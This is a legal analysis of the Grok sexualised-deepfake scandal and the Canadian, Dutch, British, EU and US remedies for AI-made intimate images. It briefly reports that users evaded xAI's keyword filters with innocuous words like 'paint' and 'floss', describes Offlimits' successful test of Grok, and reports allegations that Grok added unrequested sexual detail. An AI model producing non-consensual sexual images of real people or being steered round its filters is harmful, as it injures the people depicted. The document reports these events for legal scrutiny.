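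Before the scandal, xAI prohibited showing real people "in a pornographic manner". It also used filters for words such as "child" and databases of digital fingerprints from known child abuse images. According to the companies, users got past the safeguards with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". The fingerprint databases would not have helped much because Grok was making new images.

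The companies say they learned of the problem on 28 December 2025 and immediately began searching for offending posts. But xAI did not block the public Grok account from making such images until 8 January, or the other versions of Grok until 14 January. Dufresne called a delay of more than ten days "insufficient and untimely". The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images over almost exactly those days.

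The companies produced little evidence that their measures worked. X Corp. told the commissioner in March that violations had fallen by about half, but didn't give the original total. It had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, but that number depends on how many people noticed an image and reported it. xAI had no reliable way to count the images made in its separate app.

The best evidence in the companies' favour came from an outside group, AI Forensics, whose work Dufresne cites. It found people in minimal clothing in more than half of its sample of Grok images from around New Year, but in only about 10% by 13–14 January. This suggests the first restrictions had a large effect. The data don't show how many of the remaining images depicted people who had not consented, and Dufresne found that users could still make and share such images.

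### What he recommended and what they refused

Dufresne sent the companies his preliminary findings before publishing the final version. They rejected his conclusions but accepted most of his recommendations.

| Recommendation | Deadline | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine on all products until the safeguards are shown to be sufficient | Immediately | Refused |
| Set up a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in image generators and other new products | Six months | Accepted, though the companies say they already have one |
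| Provide an independent audit of the safeguards, with statistics | Every year until the problem is fully resolved | Accepted |
| Prove that they regularly look for images that get past the safeguards | Six months | Accepted |
| Report progress on clearer warnings to users and better reporting and assessment systems | Three months | Accepted |

They also promised quarterly reports with evidence of how well the safeguards work. By the time of the final findings, xAI had improved its detection of requests to remove or alter clothing and had stopped non-paying users from making pictures in the image section of its app.

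The companies argued that these changes made a suspension unnecessary. Their argument has some merit, because a suspension would also have stopped everyone from making harmless pictures with Grok Imagine. Dufresne based his investigation on the companies' written answers and public sources, and he describes no test of the new safeguards. He therefore established that the companies had not shown that the safeguards worked, but not that the safeguards were failing in June.

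The commissioner was still entitled to ask for proof. The companies had the data and had already told him that their earlier response was effective. For the new safeguards, they offered promises rather than results, saying that these "will improve" detection and that xAI "aims to improve" prevention over time. Article 5(2) of the GDPR puts the burden of proof on the company more explicitly.

However, the commissioner asked for a lot. In his summary, he wanted proof that the safeguards were "fully mitigating this issue", but no filter will stop every determined user. He could have set a maximum failure rate in independent testing, which would have given the companies a definite standard to meet and made a refusal harder to defend.

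The recommendations offer little to people whose images Grok had already altered, because they do not require the companies to notify or compensate them. X Corp. says it has removed illegal content from X, but the people depicted have no way to confirm that their own images are gone.

### Well-founded, not resolved and not enforceable

Dufresne classed the complaint as "well-founded (and not resolved at the date of this report)", meaning that the companies had broken the law and had not yet corrected the violations. The "not resolved" label has no automatic consequence.

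*Third time's the charm*, a commentary by the law firm Blakes, describes the commissioner as largely an ombudsman who investigates and makes recommendations. He can't fine a company or order it to comply. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), he used the case to call for both powers, which Ireland's DPC already has.

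The commissioner may have been so quick partly because he can recommend changes but not order them. His procedure can therefore be lighter than one that might end in a fine of hundreds of millions of euros. He also had no other national authorities to consult, and he analyzed both companies in one document because he considered the matter urgent.

If the companies don't do enough, Dufresne's next step is the Federal Court, which can order a company to change its practices. *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), quotes him describing that route as "lengthy" and "expensive". For example, his office published its findings against Facebook in April 2019, but the Federal Court of Appeal did not rule against the company until September 2024. The Federal Court also considers the evidence afresh,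 so he would have to prove his case against X Corp. and xAI again.

The Federal Court can also award damages, including for humiliation, but only to a complainant. Dufresne started this case himself, so it has no complainant among the people depicted. A depicted person seeking damages under PIPEDA would first have to complain to his office and wait for it to finish with the complaint, whereas under the GDPR they could go straight to court.

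### Since June 2026

No court application against X Corp. or xAI is publicly known. A complainant normally has a year from the findings to apply, so Dufresne has until about June 2027. The companies' three-month progress report was due in September, and the six-month deadlines fall around 11 December. His office does not appear to have published any of the companies' reports or said whether they have satisfied it.

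Criminal law has changed faster. Bill C-16, the Protecting Victims Act, became law one week after the findings. It makes distributing intimate deepfakes without consent a crime, as Antunes reports in *New law bars distribution of non-consensual deepfake imagery*. Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* says that most of the reforms took effect on 18 July. The maximum sentence for distributing intimate images without consent rose from five years to ten, according to Justice Canada's *Changes to sentences in Bill C-16*. The offence mainly applies to people who share images and does not require companies to change their image generators.

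Two other bills would put duties on companies. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) explains that Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would give social networks 24 hours to take down intimate images shared without consent. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* confirms that this includes "deepfake sexual images". Operators of AI chatbots would also have to reduce the risk that their chatbots communicate harmful content. That duty could apply to Grok directly, without anyone having to settle who collected the personal information.

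The bill is still before a House of Commons committee. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026) reports that only one day of public testimony remained in early December and that the committee will turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Most of the argument is about a ban on accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech, not intimate images.

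Bill C-36 would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules and introduce the fines that Dufresne wants. Penalties would reach 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of global revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*). The government tabled the bill on 15 June, four days after he published his findings. The law firm Gowling WLG counts it as the third attempt at such a reform since 2020. Parliament had not passed the bill by September.

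The bill would give the new powers to a new commission instead of Dufresne. Blakes explains that this commission would enforce both the privacy law and the online safety rules in Bill C-34. The cabinet would appoint the member responsible for privacy, whereas the present commissioner answers to Parliament. Critics could reasonably worry about the new member's independence from the government.

Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, reviewed the steps remaining before the new rules apply and concluded that Canadians are unlikely to see substantive privacy reform until 2030 or later.

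## European civil courts: image rights, injunctions and damages

Canada's privacy commissioner could only recommend that xAI suspend Grok's image generator. A civil court, by contrast, can order a company to stop, make it pay for each day it disobeys, and award money to the depicted person. In Europe, that person can rely on data protection law, personality rights, or both. Personality rights are older and come from national law, so they vary by country.

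### Why image rights already covered fabricated pictures

Section 22 of Germany's 1907 image-rights statute, the Kunsturhebergesetz, forbids distributing or publicly displaying a person's likeness without their consent. A drawing or montage counts as a likeness if people can recognise the person. The statute's exceptions, such as the one for newsworthy events, do not apply where publication would harm a legitimate interest of the person shown.

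The statute does not cover making or keeping a picture, so German courts apply the general personality right to those acts. The Federal Court of Justice recognised this right in 1954, basing it on the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and personal freedom. In 2015 the same court held that a man had to delete intimate pictures of his former partner, although she had agreed to them at the time and he had not published them. That ruling could help a student whose classmate keeps a fake nude of her on his phone. The household exemption may shield him from the GDPR, but the personality right has no such exemption. Her claim looks at least as strong as the former partner's if she never agreed to the picture.

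Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a fabricated picture in 2005 (1 BvR 240/04). A business magazine had shown Ron Sommer, then head of Deutsche Telekom, sitting on a crumbling letter T, the company's logo. Any reader could see that his head had been placed on another man's body. Sommer complained that someone had also stretched the image of his head by about 5%, changing his features in a way that readers would not notice.

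The Federal Court of Justice had dismissed his claim because it regarded the picture as satire. The Constitutional Court overturned that ruling and sent the case back, reasoning that people trust a photograph to show what someone really looks like. An altered photograph that passes for genuine therefore makes a false statement of fact about the person, even if the change is flattering, and free speech gives such statements little protection.

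If a 5% stretch can infringe this right, a realistic invented body surely can. The decision is less useful against a picture with a prominent "FAKE" stamp, because nobody would think it was genuine. The depicted person would then have to rely on the protection of her dignity or on the 1907 statute, which requires her consent whether or not anyone believes the picture is real.

French courts developed the right to one's image case by case. The case usually counted as the first, in 1858, concerned a drawing of the actress Rachel on her deathbed, so the right was never limited to photographs. Judges now rely mainly on Article 9 of the Civil Code, which protects private life and allows urgent orders before a full trial. Since 1996, France's highest civil court has held that a breach of Article 9 entitles the victim to compensation without separate proof of harm.

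Damages can be tiny, however. In 2008 Nicolas Sarkozy, then president, sued over a voodoo doll that bore his face and came with a set of pins. The Paris Court of Appeal found that the doll offended his dignity, even though nobody could have mistaken it for him. It refused to ban the doll, ordered a notice on the packaging and awarded him one euro. A private woman shown in a fake nude has a much stronger case for a ban, because she has no public role to satirise.

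### The Dutch order against Grok

Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online sexual abuse, sued xAI, X Corp. and X's Irish company in Amsterdam because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, calls the resulting order the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over sexual abuse content.

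Offlimits used summary proceedings, in which a judge makes a provisional decision on an urgent matter. Offlimits wrote to the companies on 4 February 2026 and at first received no reply. It served its summons on 24 February, and the judge heard the case on 12 March. The district court gave judgment on 26 March, 50 days after the letter (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026).

No depicted person had to take part in Offlimits' lawsuit. Dutch law lets a foundation sue to protect the interests of others, and the conditions are lighter if it pursues a public-interest aim. It also mattered that Offlimits was not asking for damages.

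The case also did not have to wait for the Irish inquiry, because Article 79 of the GDPR lets people sue a controller where they live. The judge identified the controllers from the companies' privacy policies, in which xAI and X's Irish company describe themselves as controllers for people in the Netherlands. Oddly, the judgment treats Offlimits as the data subject, although a foundation has no personal data of its own. An appeal court might want a better explanation.

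Both sides agreed that Grok should not undress people without their consent, but they disagreed about whether it still could. On 6 March the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that it could. Three days later Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real person and got back a sexualised video, without any check that the person had consented. The companies replied that the version of Grok built into X refused when they repeated Offlimits's requests.

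That did not persuade the judge. The companies had said that Grok could not generate child abuse material, but also that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance. They had not tested requests that mentioned a child's age, because such requests are illegal. Their list of the places where the January safeguards applied also left out Grok's separate app.

One video and a handful of pictures were enough here because the judge asked only whether there was justified doubt about the safeguards. They are modest evidence about a system that makes millions of images, but Offlimits did offer a recent test of whether the safeguards worked, which the Canadian findings lack.

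The ban on undressing people rests on the GDPR. For child abuse material, the judge relied on general Dutch tort law, since a picture of an invented child need not involve anyone's personal data. Offlimits (2026) also lists portrait rights, criminal law and the Digital Services Act among the rules that such tools break, but the judge did not need them. The GDPR reasoning is very short and doesn't address a lawful basis under Article 6 or whether the images are data about someone's sex life, so it gives other courts little guidance on those points.

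The companies argued, as they did in Canada, that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge answered that a court can order a company to prevent harm without first deciding whether it is liable for that harm. Since xAI controls what Grok can do, it is the obvious party to prevent unlawful images. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, reads the ruling as putting that duty on X as well. The judge's reasoning makes an injunction easier to win, but it leaves open whether the companies are liable, which a claim for damages would have to settle.

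The order forbids xAI to generate or distribute sexual images that partly or wholly undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. X Corp. and X's Irish company may not offer Grok on X while xAI is in breach. Each company must also explain in writing to Offlimits how it is complying. A company that disobeys owes 100,000 euros a day, up to 10 million, so the three together could owe 30 million. The money would go to Offlimits, not to the state or anyone shown in the images, although Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) calls these sums fines.

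The Dutch order covers "partly" undressing someone, which makes it broader than the new EU ban on nudification tools, which leaves out partial nudity that exposes no intimate parts. A fake bikini picture could therefore breach the order without breaching the ban, although xAI could argue that not every bikini picture is sexual.

The order legally protects only residents of the Netherlands. Offlimits says it works worldwide because Grok does not check where the people in photographs live. That is true in practice, because if xAI cannot tell who lives in the Netherlands, the safest way to comply is to stop Grok from undressing anyone. Offlimits might struggle to collect the penalties from the two American companies in the United States.

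There is no public sign of an appeal or of any penalty payment. The time limit for an appeal in summary proceedings is usually four weeks. A provisional ruling doesn't bind a court that later hears the full case.

### Jess Asato's claim in London

Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, publicly criticised Grok in January 2026 for sexualising women. Users then used it to make images of her in a bikini, and a video in which a group of men chloroform her and lift her skirt. Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) reports her account that X repeatedly rejected complaints about the material and removed it only after a lawyer got in touch.

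She sued xAI in the High Court on 3 June. English law gives people no general right to their own image, so she relies on breaches of UK data protection law and on misuse of private information, a civil wrong that English judges developed in the early 2000s. Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI* notes that the court will have to consider an AI developer's liability under two areas of law that were not designed for AI.

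Lawyers for the British lawmaker suing xAI blame the design of Grok. They allege that it sometimes added sexual details that users had not requested, and that its built-in instructions included "assume good intent" and placed no restrictions on adult sexual content. If they can prove this, xAI will find it much harder to blame users. In Claims Journal's *British Lawmaker Sues Musk's xAI Over Sexualized Grok Images* (2026), her lawyer Ravi Naik calls the case one of the first to test liability for how a company designs an AI system.

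Asato is seeking a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully, compensation under Article 82 of the UK GDPR, and damages, including aggravated damages, which English courts can add when a defendant's behaviour has made the injury worse. In July she also sought a compliance order under section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), the order would require xAI to delete every copy of the images and adopt "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok can neither generate images of her nor train on her data.

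Filtering requests by name would not be enough to permanently stop Grok from sexualising one claimant, because users can upload her photograph without naming her. To catch those requests, Grok would have to compare the faces in everyone else's pictures with hers. It would be simpler for xAI to stop Grok from sexualising any real person. The court might hesitate to order that in a case brought by one claimant, but xAI could choose it as the easiest way to comply.

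xAI says it already restricted such edits in January. In ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026), Asato compares this to a car maker that recalls a faulty model, which does nothing for people the fault has already hurt. That is a good answer on damages. It is a weaker answer on the compliance order, because a judge may see less need to order safeguards that exist and work. Her lawyers would do well to run the kind of test that Offlimits did.

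By late October the court had not granted the order. In November the company, now called SpaceXSI, filed a defence denying liability, as Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports. One of its arguments is that the images were clearly fictional, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's AI subsidiary rejects liability in UK lawmaker's lawsuit* (2026).

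That argument might have some force under the German photomontage decision, which depends on a picture passing for genuine. It looks weaker against Asato's data protection claim, since a false or invented picture of a real person can still be her personal data. On misuse of private information, the English Court of Appeal said in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006) that the test is whether information is private, not whether it is true. But a fake bikini picture reveals nothing she had kept private, so xAI can argue that it contains no private information. The video that implies a sexual assault is a better basis for her misuse of private information claim.

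The defence came more than five months after the claim. The Dutch judge issued an order one month after the summons, but didn't have to decide whether xAI owed anyone money.

### What Article 82 compensates

The CJEU set out the conditions for compensation under the GDPR in May 2023, in C-300/21. Austria's postal service had used statistics to guess people's political leanings. One man was upset that it had linked him to a party he did not support and sought 1,000 euros, although the service had not shared the guess with anyone. The Court held that a claimant must show a breach of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between the two, but that national courts cannot require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

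Later rulings held that damage can include a well-founded fear that someone will misuse the data (C-340/21) or a brief loss of control over it (C-200/23). A purely hypothetical risk is not enough (C-687/21). In 2025 the English Court of Appeal also rejected a seriousness threshold for claims under UK data protection law.

A depicted person is unlikely to have difficulty proving distress, especially if she has needed therapy. Causation can be harder to prove, because if a picture appeared on five websites, each operator may argue that the others caused the harm. Article 82(4) makes each controller liable for the whole amount, but only if they were involved in the same processing. She does not have to prove fault, because the controller must prove that it was not in any way responsible.

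Compensation under Article 82 must cover the damage in full but not punish the controller. In C-667/21 the Court held that the seriousness of the controller's fault does not affect the amount, so a judge can't increase an award because xAI is rich or was careless. Asato therefore has more to gain from adding a claim for misuse of private information, which allows aggravated damages. The rule also limits deterrence. If a thousand people each won 7,000 euros, the sum that the first Romanian court awarded in *Russmedia*, xAI would pay 7 million euros, less than the maximum penalty that the Dutch order sets for each of the three companies.

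Compensation need not be money. C-507/23 concerned a Latvian journalist known for his expertise on cars. A consumer protection agency had published a video about buying used cars with a character who imitated him, although he had objected. He claimed 2,000 euros, and the first court ordered the agency to apologise and pay him 100 euros. The appeal court then removed the payment. The CJEU accepted that an apology can be sufficient compensation if national law allows it and it fully makes up for the damage. That is plausible for an unwanted imitation like this one, but it is hard to imagine an apology fully making up for a fake nude that classmates have seen.

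In September 2025 the Court of Justice held in *Quirin Privatbank* (C-655/23) that the GDPR itself gives people no right to a preventive injunction against further unlawful processing, although member states may provide one. Someone who wants an order like the one in Amsterdam therefore needs a basis in national law.

### How much courts have awarded

The known civil awards for intimate images mostly concern real ones.

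| Court | What the defendant did | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel, Germany, 2006 | Put nude photographs of a former partner on a file-sharing network | €25,000 |
| Hamm, Germany, 2017 | Published a sexual photograph of the claimant online | €7,000, reduced from €20,000 |
| High Court, London, 2023 (*FGX v Gaunt*) | Secretly filmed his partner naked and posted the images on a pornographic website | About £97,000, of which £60,000 was for the injury itself |

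All three defendants were individuals the claimant knew. The London award was larger partly because the woman had developed a lasting psychiatric illness and the total included the cost of treatment.

No European civil court is known to have awarded damages for an AI-generated intimate image, whether under Article 82 or for a breach of personality rights. Computer Weekly reports that nobody depicted in Grok's sexual deepfakes has yet received redress and that Asato's case may produce the first compensation in the UK for a sexually explicit deepfake. The lack of awards probably has more to do with how recent these images are, and how hard it is to find someone to sue, than with any legal rule that fakes merit lower damages. A court could still award less for a fake if few people saw it or if nobody believed it. But the London award depended heavily on the harm the images had done to the claimant's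 health, and a fake can cause such harm too.

German courts may award very little when the harm is slight. After strangers collected Facebook users' details in bulk, the Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that 100 euros might be appropriate for the mere loss of control over that data. The court allows compensation for a breach of the general personality right only if the breach is serious and no other remedy is adequate. A realistic sexual fake on a public website should meet that test, but a picture that one friend saw and deleted might not. Article 82 of the GDPR has no threshold of seriousness, so it may be the better route for the deleted picture if the household exemption does not block the claim.

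### The Danish and Spanish proposals

*Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) finds that since 2023, new rules on harmful online information have increasingly focused on victims' rights, platforms and content labelling. Denmark and Spain have proposed rules that would give individuals more control over AI imitations.

In July 2025, Denmark's government published a draft amendment to the Copyright Act that would prohibit making a realistic digital imitation of a person's physical characteristics, such as face or voice, available to the public without that person's consent. Protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. The depicted person could demand removal and seek compensation under general Danish law.

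The Danish draft exempts satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation is disinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or interests. A user could try to defend a fake nude of a politician as satire. That defence should fail if the image shows a private person who is not the subject of any public debate. The draft covers only imitations made available to the public, so it would not help against a copy that stays on a phone.

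The Danish government planned for its draft rules to take effect on 31 March 2026, but it is uncertain whether they are in force. Even without them, a depicted person in Denmark can rely on the GDPR and existing criminal law.

In January 2026, Spain's government approved a first draft of a new law on honour, privacy and one's own image, to replace one from 1982. It would expressly cover images and voices that AI has created or altered, with particular attention to advertising. People could consent to the use of their image from the age of 16, and posting a picture on a social network would not count as permission for others to reuse it elsewhere. Creative, satirical or fictional imitations of public figures would be lawful if they were clearly labelled as AI-generated.

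The labelling rule suits a comedy sketch but not sexual images, because a label does little to reduce the harm they cause. Parliament could solve this by excluding sexual images from the exception. The draft needed a second approval from the government and then an absolute majority in the lower house, and it does not appear to have become law.

Spain's 1982 law already allows a court to stop an unlawful use of someone's image and award damages. It presumes harm once the person depicted has proved the interference, which makes it easier to use than Article 82 of the GDPR. Claimants have four years to sue, so if the Almendralejo families kept their civil claims, they would probably have to sue by about autumn 2027.

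### Costs, publicity and speed

The Amsterdam court ordered the companies to pay 2,226.57 euros towards Offlimits's costs, including 1,177 euros for its lawyers. Dutch courts normally use a fixed scale for lawyers' fees, and Offlimits's actual bill for a case against three companies was surely many times higher. In England the loser usually has to pay most of the winner's costs, so a claimant who loses to a large technology company could owe far more than she hoped to win. German fees depend on the value of the claim, which makes the risk easier to predict.

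A depicted person who does not know who made the image can sometimes ask a court to order the platform to identify the maker. English judges can order an innocent company to identify a wrongdoer, and German law has a similar procedure for certain illegal content. This extra step adds time and expense. It also fails if the platform has only a false name and a disposable email address, so she may do better to sue the platform or the operator.

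She may also fear that a lawsuit will draw attention to the picture she wants people to forget. English courts can let a claimant sue under initials, as the woman in *FGX v Gaunt* did, and German courts remove names from the judgments they publish. But these measures don't hide her identity from a defendant who knows her, and she may have to describe the images in front of him at a hearing. Asato is a politician who wants publicity for her cause and hopes others will join her claim, but few private individuals are in that position. An action by an organisation like Offlimits spares victims the exposure and the cost, but in the Dutch case it brought them no money.

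An urgent injunction is usually the most useful civil court remedy for getting an image removed. A German court can grant one within days, sometimes without a hearing. Many German courts expect the depicted person to apply within one or two months of learning about the image and will otherwise treat the matter as no longer urgent. If it turns out that the court should not have granted the injunction, she may have to compensate the other side. That risk is small when the image is a realistic nude she never agreed to, as long as she has sued the right person.

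## United States: privacy statutes, publicity rights and suits against xAI

The United States has no general data protection law. A depicted person has to find a statute or court-made rule that covers the image, and her options vary by state. Suppose Anna, the student in the earlier example, lives in the United States and Tom uploads her public profile picture to an image generator run by a large American company. Under the GDPR, the company would need a lawful basis to process the photograph. Most American laws apply only in narrower circumstances, such as when the company scans her face, uses it to sell something or shows her naked.

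### California's privacy act

About twenty states have general consumer privacy laws. The best known, the California Consumer Privacy Act, binds only businesses above a certain size, so it doesn't apply to Tom or to many small operators of nudification tools.

The act defines personal information almost as broadly as the GDPR does, but excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person has lawfully made available to the general public. That exclusion probably covers Anna's profile picture, but probably not the fake nude, because she never published it.

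Even if the act covers the nude, it gives Anna few remedies. She can make a business delete only information that it collected from her, and this photograph came from Tom. She can sue only over a data breach, when poor security lets someone steal or leak certain listed kinds of data. A photograph is not on that list unless the company used or stored it for facial recognition. The damages are $100 to $750 per incident, adjusted for inflation, or her actual losses if they are higher. Only the state's attorney general or its privacy agency can enforce the rest of the act, and neither has to take up her case.

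### Face geometry in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, the basis for the Clearview settlement, does let individuals sue. It excludes photographs but covers a "scan of hand or face geometry", and several federal judges have held that a scan made from a photograph can count. Anna's claim would therefore concern the software's measurements of her face, and the nude image would be almost irrelevant.

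A tool that only paints a new body below the neck may not measure Anna's face. A tool that preserves a face across many pictures might, but *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024) would be an obstacle to her claim. Zellmer had no Facebook account, but friends had uploaded photographs of him. Facebook converted faces in such photographs into strings of numbers to check whether they matched users who had agreed to face recognition. A federal appeals court held that the act covers only data that can identify someone, and found no evidence that these numbers could identify a non-user. Anna would have to show that the image generator's internal data could identify her.

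If she managed that, she would not need to prove any harm beyond the violation itself. The Illinois Supreme Court established this in 2019, in a case about a 14-year-old whose thumbprint an amusement park had taken. She could claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since an amendment in 2024, repeated scans of one person by the same method count as a single violation, so Anna might recover no more for fifty fakes than for one.

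### Publicity rights and privacy torts

The right of publicity suits a celebrity whose face is used in advertising better than a student whose classmate wants to humiliate her. Section 3344 of California's Civil Code requires the defendant to have knowingly used someone's likeness on or in products, or to advertise or sell something. Tom has not used Anna's likeness to sell anything. Anna could argue that the company used her likeness in its product, but the company will say that it sold access to software and never chose her face. A winning claimant gets $750 or her actual damages, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the use. Anna would be taking a real risk for a small sum, because the loser pays the winner's legal fees.

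Most states also recognise privacy torts, which are civil wrongs that judges developed, but these fit fakes badly. Intrusion on seclusion requires prying into something private, but Tom copied a picture anyone could see. Public disclosure of private facts requires a fact, but the body in the image is invented. Appropriation of a likeness resembles the right of publicity, though some states do not require a commercial purpose for this tort.

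The tort of false light fits AI-generated intimate images best. It covers publicity that gives a false impression of someone, if that impression would be highly offensive to a reasonable person and the defendant knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. But the picture must reach the public or a large number of people, so sending it to one friend is not enough. Several states, including New York, Texas and Minnesota, do not recognise this tort.

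Defamation claims are available in every state, but a picture with "FAKE" printed across it may not contain a false statement. Anna could also sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires extreme and outrageous conduct. That claim could work well against Tom, who knew whom he was hurting, but a company whose software processed her photograph automatically would argue that it didn't know about her.

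### Statutes on intimate images

Since October 2022 a federal law, 15 U.S.C. 6851, has let people sue anyone who discloses an intimate picture of them while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that they have not consented. The claimant can choose actual damages or a fixed $150,000, and can also recover legal fees.

Congress wrote this law with genuine pictures in mind. It covers images of the uncovered genitals and certain other parts "of an identifiable individual", and Tom could argue that the parts shown in his picture belong to no real person. Anna could reply that the definition requires only part of her body to appear, and that her face is part of her body. Her reading is possible but risky to rely on.

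State laws on synthetic images avoid this problem. Section 1708.86 of California's Civil Code expressly covers computer-generated nude body parts presented as a real person's, and a disclaimer on the image is no defence. Since January 2026 it has also covered anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids the abuse. Claimants can choose statutory damages of between $1,500 and $50,000, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. New York has allowed civil claims over digitally made sexual depictions since 2021.

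If Tom discloses the nude image, the California statute is Anna's best option against him. The statute requires nudity or sexual conduct, so it would not help her if he had asked for an image of her in a bikini. It also does not cover an image that he makes and keeps to himself.

### Section 230 and images that a company's own model makes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". If Tom posts the fake on a social network, Anna generally can't win damages from the network for hosting it, even if it ignored her complaints. In the EU, after *Russmedia*, a website may owe her compensation even for the period before she complained.

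The statute has exceptions for federal crimes, some sex-trafficking claims and intellectual property. Courts disagree on whether the intellectual property exception includes the right of publicity. In 2021 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that it did, in the case of a newsreader whose photograph had appeared in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The federal appeals court that covers California limits the exception to federal intellectual property, so it does not cover state publicity rights.

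It is an open question whether Section 230 protects a company whose own model generates the image. A company loses protection for anything that it is "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing. Under *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. xAI's best argument is that the user picked the photograph and was the only one to ask for the woman in it to be undressed, and that Grok carried out this unlawful instruction as a neutral tool.

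The argument against Section 230 protection is stronger, because Grok generated the body from a clothed photograph and a few words that the user supplied. xAI's position is weakest when Grok adds nudity that nobody requested, as it did in the video of Taylor Swift. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI, though their opinion does not bind courts. No federal appeals court appears to have decided the question.

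X Corp. could also argue, as X's Irish company could, that xAI runs the public Grok account. Grok's posts would then be information from "another" provider under Section 230. Courts usually treat companies in the same group as separate, so the argument could succeed even if Section 230 does not protect xAI itself.

### The First Amendment

A law against sexual images restricts speech because of its content. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such laws, which means the state must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than it needs to.

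The highest courts of Vermont (*State v. VanBuren*), Minnesota (*State v. Casillas*, 2020) and Indiana (*State v. Katz*, 2022) applied strict scrutiny and upheld their states' laws against sharing genuine intimate images. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld its state's law under a more lenient test in *People v. Austin* (2019).

These decisions rely heavily on privacy. In *VanBuren*, a woman had sent nude photographs of herself to a man, and the defendant posted them on the man's Facebook page. The court upheld the statute but dismissed the charge because prosecutors had not shown that the woman could reasonably expect the man to keep the pictures private. A state defending a law on fakes cannot use the same reasoning, since a fake exposes nothing that the person had kept private.

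The state can argue instead that the image is false and harmful. Falsehood alone is not enough, because in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. But a realistic fake nude does specific harm to a particular person, much as defamation does, and in that respect the state's case may be stronger than for a genuine picture. Labelled fakes are harder to ban on this basis. In 1988 the Supreme Court protected an obviously untrue sexual parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell, but he was a public figure and the parody was text, not a realistic image. To ban a labelled fake of a private woman, a state would have to persuade judges that protecting her dignity is a compelling interest even when nobody is deceived.

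The First Amendment gives less protection to sexual images of real children. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), a lawyer had altered stock photographs of two girls to show them in sexual acts, for use as courtroom exhibits. A federal appeals court upheld an award of $150,000 to each girl and held that the First Amendment did not protect the images. Another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, was more cautious in *United States v. Anderson* (2014), applying strict scrutiny to a similar altered image of a child, but it still upheld the conviction.

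The Eighth Circuit also covers Minnesota, where xAI is challenging the state's new ban on nudification tools. Lawmakers passed the ban by 197 votes to one. It prohibits software developers, website operators and others from letting users create realistic images of an intimate body part that the original photograph did not show. xAI argues in its lawsuit that the definition of "intimate part" is too broad and includes body parts that people routinely display in public, according to Fortune (2026). Minnesota replies that xAI has no standing to assert its users' rights and that most uses of the law are plainly constitutional, according to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026). Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department has sided with xAI.

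xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it, first on 31 July and again on 4 September. In passages that the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes, he reasoned that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue. He did not decide the First Amendment question.

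MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold on 2 October while the case continues, so Minnesota could enforce its ban for only two months. The order is a bad sign for the state, though not a final ruling. Judges normally consider the requesting party's chances of success before granting such an order.

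xAI also told the appeals court that Grok has "rigorous protections" against making sexualised images of real people. If so, the ban should cost the company little. xAI could answer that no filter stops every user and that it fears penalties for the failures.

### Ashley St. Clair's suit

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. According to Newsday, she alleges that users had Grok make sexualised images of her, including one that altered a photograph of her fully dressed at 14 to show her in a bikini.

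St Clair's case has been almost entirely about where she may sue. X's terms of service direct users to courts in northern Texas. xAI moved her case to federal court and sued her in Texas for breaking the terms. In April she called the Texas lawsuit "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v St Clair*.

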